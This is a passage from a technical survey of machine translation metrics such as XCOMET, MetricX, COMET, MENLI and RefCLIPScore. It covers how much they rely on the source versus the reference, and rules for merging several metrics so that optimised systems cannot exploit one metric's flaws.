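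XCOMET also differs from COMET in its training data. Human-rated translations contain few severe failures, so the team added synthetic hallucinations, translations with content detached from the source. They replaced some candidates with a random sentence and others with an unrelated translation that resembles the source in meaning. In a third group, they repeated a phrase of two to four words up to ten times.

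The larger of its two versions, XCOMET-XXL, agreed with human scores better than COMET-22 did, with an average τ of 0.432 against 0.361. Guerreiro and colleagues then planted errors in good Chinese-to-English translations. XCOMET-XXL failed to detect any error in 0.2% of the translations with a negation error and 2.9% of those with a wrong number. It missed more when text had been added (10.7%) or when a language model had masked and refilled words (17.0%). The smaller XCOMET-XL did better on these two kinds of error, missing 3.7% and 5.0%.

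They also tested the metric on real hallucinations, in a collection of more than 3,400 German-to-English translations that also contained other errors. They measured AUROC, the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen hallucination below a randomly chosen other translation. XCOMET-XXL reached 0.890 with the reference and 0.902 with only the source, and XCOMET-XL reached 0.865 and 0.885. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that the metric relies too much on the reference when it has one, because a hallucination can share words with it. On fully detached hallucinations, which have little to do with the source, the reference raised XCOMET-XXL's result slightly, from 0.959 to 0.964.

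### MetricX-24-Hybrid: mixed inputs and synthetic failures

*MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's unified metric, which is built on the 13-billion-parameter version of mT5, another multilingual language model. The input is a single text with short labels marking the source, the candidate and the reference. Unlike XCOMET, the metric needs only one run and has no hand-set weights. Its training examples come in the same three formats as UniTE's, so the network is also trained to score when either the source or the reference is missing.

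Juraska and colleagues hoped that training on this mixture would make the metric give less weight to bad references. They compared this hybrid with a version that always had both texts in training, using pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of translations of the same sentence that a metric and human annotators rank alike. On Chinese-to-English translations with the original references, which were known to be poor, the hybrid was 0.5 percentage points more accurate. With newly written references, the difference was 0.04 points. We would expect this pattern if the training worked, but the differences are small and the team ran each experiment only once.

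The other addition was a set of synthetic failures. The team took past WMT translations and created seven kinds of example, each with a fixed MQM score (25 is the worst):

- **Empty translations**, scored 25.
- **Gibberish**, made of random words from the target language and scored 25.
- **Fluent but unrelated text**, a reference for some other sentence, scored 25.
- **Undertranslation**, with a sentence removed or 20% to 80% of the words cut from the end, scored 5 to 25.
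- **Duplication**, the same translation twice in a row, scored 25.
- **Missing punctuation** at the end of a reference, scored 1.
- **Exact copies of the reference**, scored 0.

They left the duplications out of the final training data because the metric learned to detect them anyway. To measure the effect of the other synthetic examples, they made a test set by the same methods and paired each synthetic text with the translation or reference it was made from. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the hybrid metric ranked correctly when it had the reference. The final training stage used human MQM scores, either alone or with direct assessment scores, synthetic examples or both.

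| Failure | MQM only | + direct assessment | + synthetic | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 51.4 | 53.6 | 94.1 | 97.3 |
| Gibberish | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Unrelated | 81.0 | 92.1 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| Undertranslation | 68.8 | 82.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Duplication | 87.6 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| Missing punctuation | 83.7 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 82.4 |

Synthetic examples helped most with empty translations, and also helped a lot with unrelated text and undertranslation. Part of the improvement came from the extra human ratings, including nearly all of it for duplication. Nothing helped much with missing punctuation. Juraska and colleagues think some of the synthetic examples for missing punctuation gave the wrong signal, because they were labeled as if the references behind them were perfect, and some were not.

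Without the extra data, the metric ranked a real translation above an empty string only about half the time. Adding the data changed the metric's agreement with human MQM scores by less than half a percentage point on each test set. A developer who checked only that agreement would therefore have had no warning that an empty output could score well, though an optimiser could have found this flaw.

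The repair also covers only failures that somebody anticipated, and the test set contains the same kinds of failure as the training data. Copying the source text is not among these seven kinds. The exact copies of the reference also train the metric to treat a match with the reference as perfect, even where the reference misrepresents the source. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a successor that Google entered in WMT's 2025 evaluation task.

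### Receiving the source and relying on it

A metric can receive the source and still base its score almost entirely on the reference. To find out which text matters more, Gain and colleagues took 6,902 examples from ACES, covering 14 translation directions, and changed one input at a time. For each example $i$ they kept the good translation $g_i$ and scored it three times:

$$M(s_i, g_i, r_i), \qquad M(s_j, g_i, r_i), \qquad M(s_i, g_i, r_j)$$

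The first score uses the matching source and reference. The second replaces the source with that of another example $j$ from the same language pair, so the candidate is no longer a translation of the source. The third replaces only the reference with one from another example, so the candidate is still a good translation of its source. If a metric relied mainly on the source, the second score would drop more than the third.

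All three unified metrics they tested showed the opposite on average. MetricX's scores rise when the translation appears worse.

| Metric | Original score | Source replaced | Reference replaced | Reference effect ÷ source effect | Examples where the reference mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.43 | 99.5% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.50 | 96.2% |
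| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.34 | 74.9% |

Replacing the source lowered COMET's score in 98% of examples, but by an average of only 0.042, compared with 0.435 for replacing the reference. Both replacements strongly affected the XCOMET-XXL and MetricX scores. The MetricX model here was smaller than the one in Google's experiments above, and Gain and colleagues do not say which version of COMET they used.

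The three metrics responded differently to a wrong source or a wrong reference on the same English-to-German examples. COMET started at 0.782 and fell by 0.048 with the wrong source and by 0.398 with the wrong reference, a reference-to-source ratio of 8.4. XCOMET-XXL started at 0.847 and fell by 0.419 and 0.606, a ratio of 1.4. The wrong source affected MetricX more, worsening its score by 7.99 points compared with 6.42 for the wrong reference, a ratio of 0.80. The reference mattered more to MetricX in only 30% of examples.

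For German-to-English translation, MetricX's ratio was 2.08. It depended more on the reference in all eight directions into English, with an average ratio of 1.68. The two effects were almost equal in translation out of English, at 10.81 points for the source and 10.75 for the reference, although the ratio for English-to-Russian was 1.70. One possible reason for the difference between translation into and out of English is that MetricX relies more on whichever text is in English. Gain and colleagues could not test this because every direction they used had English as the source or target language.

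### Evidence from inside the metrics

Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) approached the same question in *The Inside Story* by looking at how the metrics represent errors. They computed an importance value for each word of a candidate translation and checked whether human annotators had marked the words with the highest values as errors. The measure is again the area under a curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

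For COMET, the best method compared each word's vector only with those in the reference and averaged 0.679. Comparing with the source alone gave 0.614, and using both gave 0.669. Adding the source to the reference therefore did not help locate errors. This agrees with what Moghe and colleagues found when they used COMET-22's representations to locate errors in ACES.

UniTE benefited slightly from having both texts. Its best results were 0.660 with the source, 0.684 with the reference and 0.693 with both. When the team planted severe errors in good translations, the source clearly helped UniTE locate wrong numbers but made little difference for other errors. COMET was worse than UniTE at locating these severe errors, and was especially weak on negations, names and numbers. Rei and colleagues suspect the cause is that COMET encodes each sentence separately, which can give two different numbers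 similar vectors.

However, this method does not cover how COMET's scoring network combines the sentence vectors, so the source might still affect the score in a way that the word-level values do not capture. The replacement test avoids this problem because it measures the final score. Both methods indicate that COMET relies mainly on the reference, so that conclusion is fairly secure.

### From sensitivity to exploitation

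It is less clear what this reliance means for a system under optimisation. References can be wrong or incomplete, but they are normally translations of the right sentence, so a metric's response to a reference about something else entirely may not be a good guide to its behaviour on ordinary inputs. Optimisation also changes the candidate while the source and the reference stay fixed, whereas Gain and colleagues kept a good candidate fixed and changed the source and the reference.

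A metric with a high ratio, such as COMET at 10.43, can protect well against some failures and poorly against others. Because it gives the reference a large weight, it should heavily penalise a copy of the source. It offers less protection when a system repeats a mistake in the reference. COMET responds little even to a completely wrong source, which suggests that it would barely penalise a single wrong detail. The reference may not help either when the candidate is in the wrong language, as it did not help COMET-22 on ACES.

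The ratio also depends on design choices that have little to do with how well a metric uses the source. In XCOMET, replacing the source can change every part except the reference-only score, and those parts have a combined weight of 6/9. Replacing the reference can change every part except the source-only score, for a combined weight of 8/9. If every affected part fell by the same amount, the weights alone would make the reference matter 1.33 times as much as the source. The observed ratio was 1.50, so the weights could account for much of the difference.

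Gain and colleagues suggest that XCOMET reacts more strongly to the source than COMET because it learned to detect errors explicitly. Training on unrelated text may also matter. XCOMET and MetricX trained on candidates that matched neither the source nor the reference and had very low quality scores, so they may have learned to treat any severe mismatch as a sign of a bad translation. They would then react strongly to both replacements without checking the source carefully. Such a metric could react strongly to a source about the wrong subject but still miss a changed date.

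When only the reference is wrong, the source and the candidate still agree, so a good metric would ignore the reference. None of the three metrics did this reliably in the test, and even MetricX, which was trained on mixed inputs partly for this purpose, worsened by 12.36 points on average. A correct candidate can therefore score much worse because of a bad reference. Finding out whether bad candidates can score well requires a separate experiment that optimises a system against a metric such as UniTE, with and without the source, and examines the system's output.

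### The case for the reference

References usually make metrics more accurate, which is a reason to keep them despite the findings so far. Juraska and colleagues made a clean comparison by running the same trained network, MetricX-24-Hybrid, with and without the reference. The table gives the network's pairwise accuracy, in percent.

| Translation direction | Without the reference | With the reference |
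|---|---|---|
| English to German | 59.5 | 61.1 |
| English to Chinese | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| Chinese to English, original references | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| Chinese to English, new references | 54.4 | 55.8 |

The reference helped in every case, but the poor original references helped least. In WMT's 2025 evaluation task, the organisers also found that references still help.

Seeing the source even made some language models worse at judging translations. In *Lost in the Source Language*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked several models to score translations from 0 to 100 and varied which texts the prompt included. The table shows how often three of the models ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as human annotators did.

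| Texts in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| candidate only | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.726 |
| candidate, source | 0.876 | 0.807 | 0.646 |
| candidate, reference | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.796 |
| candidate, source, reference | 0.876 | 0.843 | 0.770 |

All three did best with the reference and no source, although the lead was statistically significant only for Llama 2 70B. Mistral did worse with the source than with the candidate alone. There were exceptions when the models scored individual sentences. For English to German, for example, Mistral agreed best with human scores when it had all three texts. Training the judges on MQM scores made them much more accurate, but including the source still reduced their accuracy.

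Huang and colleagues conclude that these models were better at comparing texts in the same language than across languages. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. It also doesn't directly apply to unified metrics, since UniTE, after training on all three input formats, did best when given both the source and the reference.

Gain and colleagues accept that the reference improves agreement with human scores but reject the conclusion that a metric can do without the source. In their view, removing the source because a judge uses it badly hides the weakness instead of fixing it. The disagreement is about which translations matter. Agreement with human scores is averaged over the outputs of ordinary systems, where a good reference usually reveals the errors. An optimised system may produce many more of the rare outputs whose errors only the source can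 reveal, and the average is weak evidence of how well a metric scores those.

Gain and colleagues propose several ways to make unified metrics rely more on the source. Developers could score the match with the source separately from the match with the reference, use several references, or hide the reference at random during training. They could also train on examples with a replaced source or reference. Gain and colleagues did not test these proposals. UniTE, XCOMET and MetricX already train on some examples without a reference, and at least XCOMET and MetricX still depend more on the reference than on the source on average. Training on replaced texts would probably improve a metric's result on the replacement test, so developers would need a different test to see whether the metric had learned to check the meaning of the source. Gain and colleagues similarly warn against maximising sensitivity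 to the source for its own sake.

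## Rules for merging the scores of separate metrics

In an ensemble, unlike in a unified metric, the developer chooses how to merge the comparisons with the source and the reference. The same metrics can resist exploitation well or badly depending on that choice.

### The main rules

Most rules need scores on a common scale. BLEU runs from 0 to 100, for example, while COMET scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. Developers first flip any metric on which low is good, such as MetricX, and then usually apply one of two conversions:

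$$m' = \frac{m - \min}{\max - \min} \qquad\text{or}\qquad m' = \frac{m - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Min-max rescaling (the left-hand formula) sets the lowest score in a collection of translations to 0 and the highest to 1. Standardisation (the right-hand formula) subtracts the average $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Both results depend on which translations are in the collection, and under min-max rescaling, one extreme score can squeeze all the others into a narrow band.

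The table lists the main rules for $k$ metrics, where $m_j$ is a candidate's rescaled score on metric $j$.

| Rule | Combined score of a candidate |
|---|---|
| Mean | average of the $m_j$, with equal or unequal weights |
| Minimum | the lowest $m_j$ |
| Harmonic mean | $k$ divided by the sum of the $1/m_j$ |
| Mean rank | average of the candidate's places when each metric ranks all the candidates |
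| Median rank | the middle one of those places |
| Worst rank | the lowest of those places |
| Filtering | one metric keeps the best $N$ candidates, and another chooses among them |
| Learned combination | output of a model fitted to human scores, with the $m_j$ as its input |

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared the three rank rules on samples of 128 translations, ranked from 0 (best) to 127 (worst). It also tested the 75th percentile of the ranks, a compromise between the median and the worst rank. Ranks need no rescaling because they depend only on the order of the candidates.

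Filtering also saves computation. Kovacs and colleagues used a source-based metric to select between 4 and 64 of the 128 candidates, then ran MBR decoding on those. Keeping the 32 best candidates and using them as one another's pseudo-references takes 128 runs of the source-based metric and 1,024 of the reference-based one, compared with 16,384 reference-based runs for MBR decoding on the full sample.

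### A worked example

In the earlier example, the reference has "August" where the source has "November". An accurate translation has "November", and the reference-based and source-based metrics both score it 0.80. A translation that exploits the reference-based metric copies the reference, including the wrong month. The reference-based metric scores it 1.00, and the source-based metric scores it 0.65.

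| Candidate | Reference-based | Source-based | Mean | Minimum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| Exploiting | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.825 | 0.65 | 0.788 |
| Deceives both | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.90 | 0.924 |

The exploiting candidate has the higher mean because it scores 0.20 higher than the sound candidate on one metric and only 0.15 lower on the other. The sound candidate has the higher minimum by a wide margin, but its harmonic mean is only slightly higher. The exploiting candidate would have had the higher harmonic mean if its source-based score had been 0.67 instead of 0.65.

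The last candidate also has the wrong month, but in a sentence where the source-based metric does not detect the error. It scores higher than the sound candidate on both metrics, so it wins under all three rules and would also win under the rank rules. No sensible merging rule can reject a candidate that scores higher on both metrics, so a better rule can help only when the metrics disagree.

Taking the minimum also penalises some translations unfairly. Scores of 1.00 and 0.65 could equally belong to an excellent translation that the source-based metric underrates, and a developer cannot tell from the scores alone which metric is wrong. Choosing the minimum therefore assumes that overrating is more common, or more harmful, than underrating. That assumption is reasonable after heavy optimisation, which tends to select overrated candidates, but less so when one of the metrics is merely noisy.

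A candidate's rank depends on the other candidates in the sample. If the sound and exploiting candidates were the only two, each would come first on one metric, and they would tie. Suppose there are also 30 candidates that have source-based scores between 0.65 and 0.80 and do worse than both on the reference-based metric. The exploiting candidate then takes place 0 on the reference-based metric and place 31 on the source-based one, an average of 15.5. The sound candidate takes places 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. The exploiting candidate loses 31 places on the source-based metric and gains only one from its large lead on the reference-based metric.

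In the same sample, the result depends on the filter's cut-off. If the source-based metric keeps 32 candidates, the exploiting candidate is the last one kept, and the reference-based metric then ranks it first. If it keeps 16, the exploiting candidate is removed and the sound one is selected. Once a candidate has passed the filter, its filtering score no longer counts, so the metric used for the final choice needs to be the harder one to exploit.

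### Median and worst rank in practice

The median can differ from the mean only with three or more metrics. Suppose three metrics score one candidate translation at 0, 0 and 100, and all three score a sound candidate at 20. The first candidate has a higher mean than the sound one (33 versus 20) but a lower median (0 versus 20).

| Rule | Places 0, 0, 100 | Places 20, 20, 20 | Chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
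| Mean rank | 33.3 | 20 | sound |
| Median rank | 0 | 20 | the one at 0, 0, 100 |
| 75th percentile | 50 | 20 | sound |
| Worst rank | 100 | 20 | sound |

The median ignores a metric that disagrees with the others, which is a serious weakness if two of the three metrics are closely related. Kovacs and colleagues built one ensemble from two sizes of CometKiwi and a source-based version of MetricX. Choosing translations by median rank instead of mean rank in effect let the two CometKiwi metrics override MetricX. The average MetricX score worsened from 0.527 to 0.726 (lower is better), while the CometKiwi scores hardly changed.

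Worst rank has the opposite problem. When Kovacs and colleagues merged all their metrics, from BLEU to XCOMET, the translations chosen by worst rank scored worse than those chosen by mean rank on all 14 metrics they report averages for. The differences were small, for example 81.0 against 81.7 on XCOMET-XL and 56.1 against 57.1 on chrF. With so many metrics, a good candidate is likely to rank poorly on at least one, and worst rank then rejects it.

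The comparison does not show which rule is better, because the same metrics were used both to choose the translations and to score them. A rule that rejects candidates that exploit a metric would also lower some of these scores. The study's human raters assessed translations chosen by mean rank and by filtering, but none chosen by median or worst rank.

### Why independent errors matter

Averaging helps most when the metrics make different mistakes. Suppose each metric's score is the true quality $q$ plus an error $e_j$, every error has variance $s^2$, and any two errors have correlation $r$. The error of the mean is the average of the $e_j$. Its variance contains $k$ terms of size $s^2$, one for each metric, and $k(k-1)$ terms of size $r s^2$, one for each ordered pair of metrics:

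$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_j e_j\right) = \frac{k s^2 + k(k-1)\, r s^2}{k^2} = s^2\, \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Suppose each metric's error has variance $s^2$ and any two metrics' errors have correlation $r$. If the errors are independent, $r$ is 0 and averaging four metrics cuts the variance to a quarter of $s^2$. If $r$ is 0.8, averaging four metrics only cuts it to 85% of $s^2$, and adding more can never bring it below $r s^2$, or 80%. Using metrics that read different texts should lower $r$, while a shared language model or shared training data raises it.

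What this means for selection depends on how many candidates there are to choose from. Take 128 candidates whose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the error of the combined score be normal too, with variance $v$. The combined score then has variance $1 + v$. The largest of 128 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.6 on average, so the winning candidate has an expected score of $2.6\sqrt{1+v}$. On average a share $v/(1+v)$ of that score is error and the rest is quality:

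$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{2.6\, v}{\sqrt{1+v}}, \qquad \text{quality} = \frac{2.6}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

With an error variance of 1 for each metric, the results are as follows.

| Metrics averaged | Error variance $v$ | Quality of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.25 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| Four, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.91 | 1.62 |

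When a single metric is used to pick a translation, half of the winner's score is error. Combining four independent metrics removes more than two thirds of this overstatement and also selects a better translation. Combining four metrics correlated at 0.8 does little to reduce the overstatement or improve the selection, and even a hundred such metrics would still overstate quality by about 1.55.

For noise of this kind, the mean is also a better rule than the minimum, because the lowest of several noisy scores is noisier than their average. With two independent errors of variance 1, the error variance is 0.50 for the mean and 0.68 for the minimum. With four, it is 0.25 for the mean and 0.49 for the minimum.

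All of this assumes that the metric's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Then picking the translation with the highest score always improves quality on average, and the score only overstates the improvement. A deliberate attack breaks the assumption because the attacker looks for the largest error available instead of drawing one at random. Training can also lead to such errors, even without an attacker.

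Suppose a search produces a candidate translation with a quality of −2, and one of four independent metrics overrates it by 20 while the others rate it correctly. Its scores are 18, −2, −2 and −2. Their mean is 3, which is above the 2.91 expected for the best candidate that doesn't exploit a metric, so the bad translation will often win. Under the minimum, it scores −2 and loses. It also loses under mean rank, because first place on one metric can't make up for places near the bottom on the other three. Clipping each metric to a fixed range before averaging also limits the effect of the error. The mean therefore works well when errors are small and scattered, but the minimum or a rank rule is better when one metric has a huge error.

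### MENLI: adding a metric with different weaknesses

*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) combines existing metrics with a very different kind, based on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An NLI model gives each of these answers a probability. The metric's score is the average of the probability that the reference implies the candidate and the probability that the candidate implies the reference.

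The test used pairs of candidates in which the flawed one shared more words with the reference. For the reference "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year", the good candidate gives the amount as "one hundred billion dollars", while the flawed candidate repeats the reference but changes the amount to $814 billion. Nine kinds of error affected meaning, including wrong names, pronouns and negations, and three affected fluency, such as jumbled word order.

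One inference metric, built on the language model RoBERTa, chose correctly in 85.0% of pairs, compared with 74.8% for BLEURT and 65.3% for BERTScore. However, it agreed poorly with human scores of ordinary translations, with a correlation of 0.451 against 0.708 and 0.620. Chen and Eger therefore combined each existing metric $M$ with the inference metric $N$ in a weighted mean, after min-max rescaling:

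$$C = w N + (1 - w) M$$

One example shows why a small $w$ is enough. BERTScore gave 0.980 to a good paraphrase of a sentence about President George W. Bush and 0.982 to a version that called him "she". The inference metric gave them 0.951 and 0.000. If the inference metric has a weight of $w = 0.2$, its preference for the good paraphrase contributes 0.19 to the difference in combined scores. Rescaling would have to widen the BERTScore gap more than a hundredfold to cancel that. A mean can therefore reject a flawed candidate almost as effectively as a minimum if one metric gives that candidate a very low score.

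At this weight, the accuracy of MoverScore, a metric that compares word representations, rose from 48% to 66% on the flawed pairs, and its correlation with human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.61. For a version of BARTScore, which uses the probabilities of a text-generating model, accuracy rose from 67% to 82% and correlation from 0.59 to 0.64. Metrics trained on human scores gained less on ordinary translations. COMET's correlation improved by 1.5% and BLEURT's fell slightly, although both did 10% to 20% better on the flawed pairs. Across all the translation experiments, weights of 0.2 to 0.3 improved results on the flawed pairs by a relative 14% to 16% and agreement with human scores by a relative 5% to 6%.

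The combination also inherited the inference metric's weakness on fluency errors, where that metric did little better than chance. Excluding those errors raised the average gain on flawed pairs to between 20% and 24%. The gains on flawed pairs were only 6% to 7% for source-based scoring, where the inference model has to compare two languages.

Chen and Eger also tested whether adding any other metric would have worked as well. Combining standard metrics with BERTScore improved agreement with human scores little or not at all, and often worsened results on flawed pairs. This fits the variance formula, since BERTScore and many of those metrics have the same tolerance for near-copies. In the reference-based experiments, most of the combined metrics used only the candidate and the reference, so the improvement came from a different way of comparing the same two texts.

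### Lexical scores inside and outside COMET

Lexical metrics notice changed numbers and names that COMET tends to overlook. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, tried three ways of combining the two kinds:

- **A weighted mean** of standardised BLEU, chrF and COMET scores. The team searched for the weights that agreed best with human MQM scores, and arrived at 0.025 for BLEU, 0.045 for chrF and 0.930 for COMET.
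- **Extra inputs**, with the BLEU and chrF scores entering COMET's own scoring network, which learns during training how to use them.
- **Word tags**, which mark each piece of a word in the candidate as "OK" or "BAD" according to whether it matches the reference. COMET learns a vector for each tag and adds it to the representation of the candidate.

They compared these with a fourth approach, which retrains COMET on translations with planted errors instead of merging scores. The table gives Kendall's tau for agreement with human scores from 2022 and for DEMETR (a challenge set of about 31,000 translations into English, each with one planted error), followed by the overall ACES score.

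| Method | Human scores | DEMETR | ACES score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET alone | 0.321 | 0.875 | 9.83 |
| Weighted mean | 0.317 | 0.903 | 9.81 |
| Extra inputs | 0.323 | 0.912 | 7.95 |
| Word tags | 0.334 | 0.924 | 10.34 |
| Planted errors, no merging | 0.322 | 0.873 | 11.70 |

The weighted mean improved results on DEMETR, although the two lexical metrics together had only 7% of the weight. This is probably because the two candidates in each pair are nearly identical, so their COMET scores are close and even a small lexical difference can decide which candidate scores higher. The weighted mean agreed slightly less well with human scores than COMET alone did. The word tags did better than COMET on all three tests, probably because they show the network which words differ from the reference, while a BLEU score only shows how many do.

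On ACES, the combined metrics had both the strengths and the weaknesses of the lexical metrics. The weighted mean raised COMET's τ from 0.709 to 0.894 on untranslated text and from 0.704 to 0.828 on omissions. On translations that are too specific, such as "BMW" for "car", it lowered τ from 0.270 to 0.176, because BLEU and chrF nearly always score the wrong candidate higher. Using the extra inputs instead lowered τ further, to 0.086, even though the network could learn when to ignore them.

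COMET already depends mainly on the reference, and BLEU, chrF and the word tags add more comparisons with it. None of the three methods gives the source more influence. They should therefore help against an output that changes a name the reference has right, but not against one that copies a mistake from the reference.

### Weights learned from human scores

When weights are fitted to human scores, a few metrics typically get most of the weight, as COMET did with 0.930. *MetaMetrics-MT* (Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues, 2024) searched for the weights on nine metrics that gave the highest agreement with three years of MQM scores. Six metrics got a weight of zero. MetricX-23, which does not use the source, got 1.00, XCOMET-XL 0.27 and COMET 0.21. At WMT 2024, the combination averaged 0.725 on the competition's measures of agreement with human judgments, compared with 0.721 for the best single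 metric, MetricX-24.

Disagreement between the metrics has little effect under these weights because MetricX-23 has about 68% of the total. If a translation exploits MetricX-23 and gains 0.3 on the common scale, both source-aware metrics would have to score that translation 0.63 lower to cancel the gain. The search also drops a metric that adds nothing on ordinary translations, even if it is the only one that would catch a rare failure. Anugraha and colleagues aimed for agreement with human scores, and their weights are sensible for that goal. Finding weights that resist exploitation would require training data that includes translations that exploit the metrics.

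Choosing weights by hand is no safer. *In the Blind* (2026) combined MetricX, CometKiwi and XCOMET using manually chosen weights. The combined score correlated with human scores at 0.26 on translations from 37 WMT 2025 systems, no better than MetricX alone.

More flexible learned rules can do better or much worse. In *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026) let the weights depend on the source sentence by sorting sentences into six groups by meaning and fitting a separate rule for each. They trained on WMT data from 2021 to 2024 and tested on 2025, measuring how often a rule ordered two translations of a sentence as human annotators did. A small neural network that merged the scores without grouping reached 0.576, and grouping did not improve on this. Ordinary linear regression reached 0.481, well below the 0.562 of COMET alone, although COMET was one of its inputs.

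Zhang and colleagues point to a risk in every learned rule. The rule's inputs are only the scores of other metrics, not the errors themselves, so it can learn to use a metric's quirks as a shortcut. For example, if a metric gives too much credit for literal overlap on speech transcripts, the rule may learn to rely on that overlap. A system trained against the rule could then exploit the same quirk.

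### The harmonic mean in image captioning

The harmonic mean gives low scores more weight than the ordinary mean does, but the other scores still affect the result. For this reason, *Bridging the Terminology Gap* (2026) uses it to merge seven measures of company translations, one of which is the share of technical terms translated correctly. If six measures are at 0.9 and terminology is at 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.79 and the harmonic mean is 0.42. COMET's ranking variant applied the same formula to distances, where lower is better, so it gave more weight to the better result.

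The best-known use of the rule comes from image captioning, where the image plays the part of the source and captions written by people are the references. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions, which turns an image or a text into a vector. CLIPScore compares the vector $c$ of a candidate caption with the vector $v$ of the image and needs no reference. RefCLIPScore merges this with the candidate's similarity to the closest reference $r$ in the set $R$:

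$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

$$\text{RefCLIPScore} = \text{H}\!\left(\text{CLIPScore},\; \max\!\left(\max_{r \in R} \cos(c, r),\, 0\right)\right)$$

Here $\text{H}$ is the harmonic mean and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way. Similarities between images and captions rarely exceed 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 scales them to roughly 0 to 1. Without it, the image score would nearly always be the lower one and would dominate the harmonic mean.

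Suppose a caption has a similarity of 0.9 to a reference. If its similarity to the image is 0.3, its CLIPScore is 0.75 and its RefCLIPScore is 0.82. If the caption describes something the image does not show and their similarity is 0.1, its CLIPScore is 0.25 and its RefCLIPScore drops to 0.39. The arithmetic mean of 0.25 and 0.9 would be 0.58.

Adding the references improved agreement with human ratings on all three caption datasets. The table gives Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100, and includes the lexical metric CIDEr for comparison.

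| Collection | CIDEr (references only) | CLIPScore (image only) | RefCLIPScore (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | 43.9 | 51.2 | 53.0 |
| Flickr8K-CF | 24.6 | 34.4 | 36.4 |
| Composite | 37.7 | 53.8 | 55.4 |

Hessel and colleagues also ran a test similar to a translation challenge set. For 32,000 images, they paired a correct caption with a copy in which one thing had been changed, such as a motorcycle to a bicycle. With one reference, BERTScore chose the correct caption 88.6% of the time, CLIPScore 87.2% and RefCLIPScore 91.0%. With four references, BERTScore rose to 92.1% and RefCLIPScore to 92.6%, so the image added little when more references were available. The changes were made in advance, and no system had been optimised to raise its RefCLIPScore, so the test gives little evidence of how the rule holds up under optimisation.

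The formula has stayed in use. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation* (2023) applies it to a retrained version of CLIP, and *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) assesses RefCLIPScore in several languages.

A rule that penalises a low score on any one metric could do harm with news photographs, because their captions often name people and events that nobody could identify from the picture. One image showed a room, and the real caption explained that the home was on a tour by the Junior League of New York. CLIPScore gave a higher score to a caption about the dining room at *Elle Decor*, but people preferred one that mentioned the Junior League. Across 2,100 such judgments, CLIPScore agreed with people 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR and 91% for BLEU, which are lexical metrics. The task favoured the lexical metrics, since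 annotators had to pick the caption closer to the reference. Even so, nobody could confirm the most important part of a good caption from the image, so a low image score did not indicate a mistake.

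## Choosing among candidate translations with several metrics

A rule for merging metrics is only worth using if people find the translations it picks better. To test this, Kovacs and colleagues in 2024 asked human raters to score translations that single metrics and ensembles had picked from the same samples. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model that is now several generations old, produced 128 candidates for each source text. Reference-based metrics chose among them by MBR decoding, source-based metrics by QE reranking, and ensembles by rank rules or filtering. The baseline was greedy decoding, which uses no metric and builds one translation by taking the most probable next piece of text at each step.

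### Scores on the other metrics

MBR decoding with MetricX improved the average MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.656, while sentence-level BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1. The fall in BLEU does not prove that the translations got worse, because BLEU penalises any paraphrase. But the same pattern appeared across the other metrics, with each tending to give its best scores to translations chosen with it or a closely related metric. Translations chosen with MetricX-QE, the source-based version of MetricX, scored well on MetricX, and those chosen with CometKiwi scored well on XCOMET-XXL. Translations chosen with BLEU, chrF or YiSi scored well on similar metrics and poorly on the learned ones.

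Ensembles chose better translations than single metrics did, as measured by metrics outside the ensemble. One ensemble with no metrics from the XCOMET or CometKiwi families chose translations that scored higher on those metrics than the translations chosen by any single metric outside the two families. An ensemble without lexical metrics chose translations with higher lexical scores than any single neural metric did.

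Translations selected with MetricX-QE scored better than greedy decoding on six other metrics, five of them from a different family, but human raters judged them significantly worse. Held-out metrics were therefore unreliable here, although they are usually the best evidence a developer has without paying for human ratings.

### The human ratings

Kovacs and colleagues sampled 400 source segments in each of six language pairs. The Chinese to English and English to German segments came from WMT 2023, and raters saw them within their documents. The segments for English to Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam came from FLORES-200, a multilingual test set, and raters saw them in isolation. The raters used the MQM protocol, which assigns penalties for errors, so lower scores are better. The table gives the average penalty per segment across the six pairs. "Other" covers style, terminology and local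 conventions such as date formats.

| How the translation was chosen | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
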